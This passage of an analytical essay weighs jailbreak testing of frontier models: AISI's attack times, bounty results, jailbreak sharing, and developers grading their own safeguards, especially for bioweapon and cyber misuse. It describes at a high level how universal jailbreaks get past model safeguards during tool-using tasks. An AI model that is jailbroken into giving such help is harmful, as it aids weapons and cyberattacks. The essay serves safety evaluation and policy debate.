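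The best evidence for this view is the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours in AISI's tests. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon would need an expert's skill at breaking safeguards as well as laboratory skills. In Anthropic's last reported bounty, participants found only one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. Many failed queries from one account would give a developer good reason to investigate.

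One objection is that these figures measure the time it takes to find a jailbreak, while most attackers only have to copy one. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and shares it with 100 people, that works out to about four minutes per person. AISI's own results support this objection, since the 10-minute test used a vulnerability that was already public.

Supporters of delay can reply that publication also alerts the developer. AISI had to develop a new jailbreak for the second system, which suggests that the public ones it knew of no longer worked well enough. Peng and colleagues also showed that a classifier can learn to block most variants of an attack from one example. But if a small group keeps a jailbreak private, the developer has no public report to work from. AISI also expects further jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which suggests that fixing the reported ones leaves similar ones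 open.

The strength of each view depends on the type of misuse. Making a biological weapon requires help with many steps, so an attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working or has to keep finding new ones. A cyberattack can move much faster. The universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 worked during long tasks in which the model used tools, so an attacker might get a working program before the developer noticed anything. The case for delay is therefore stronger for biology, unless software developers can use the extra months to fix the flaws a new model would find.

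The second objection is that developers evaluate their own defences. OpenAI trained the attackers for many of its tests, ran the tests and set the criteria for a qualifying jailbreak. It also supplied the malicious queries for AISI's test of GPT-5.5. If a developer is wrong about what counts as dangerous, the error could affect every one of these steps, and a company that wants to release a product has a reason to accept a favourable result.

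Developers can answer that they give testers access that outsiders wouldn't otherwise have and publish some embarrassing results, including AISI's successes against GPT-5.6. This access makes outside testing much more useful, but the developer still chooses which version the testers see and whether to wait for a retest. When a developer changes its safeguards after a failed test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, the earlier result no longer applies to the product. Outside testers would have to attack the released version again, with queries they chose themselves, and publish how long they tried even if they found nothing.
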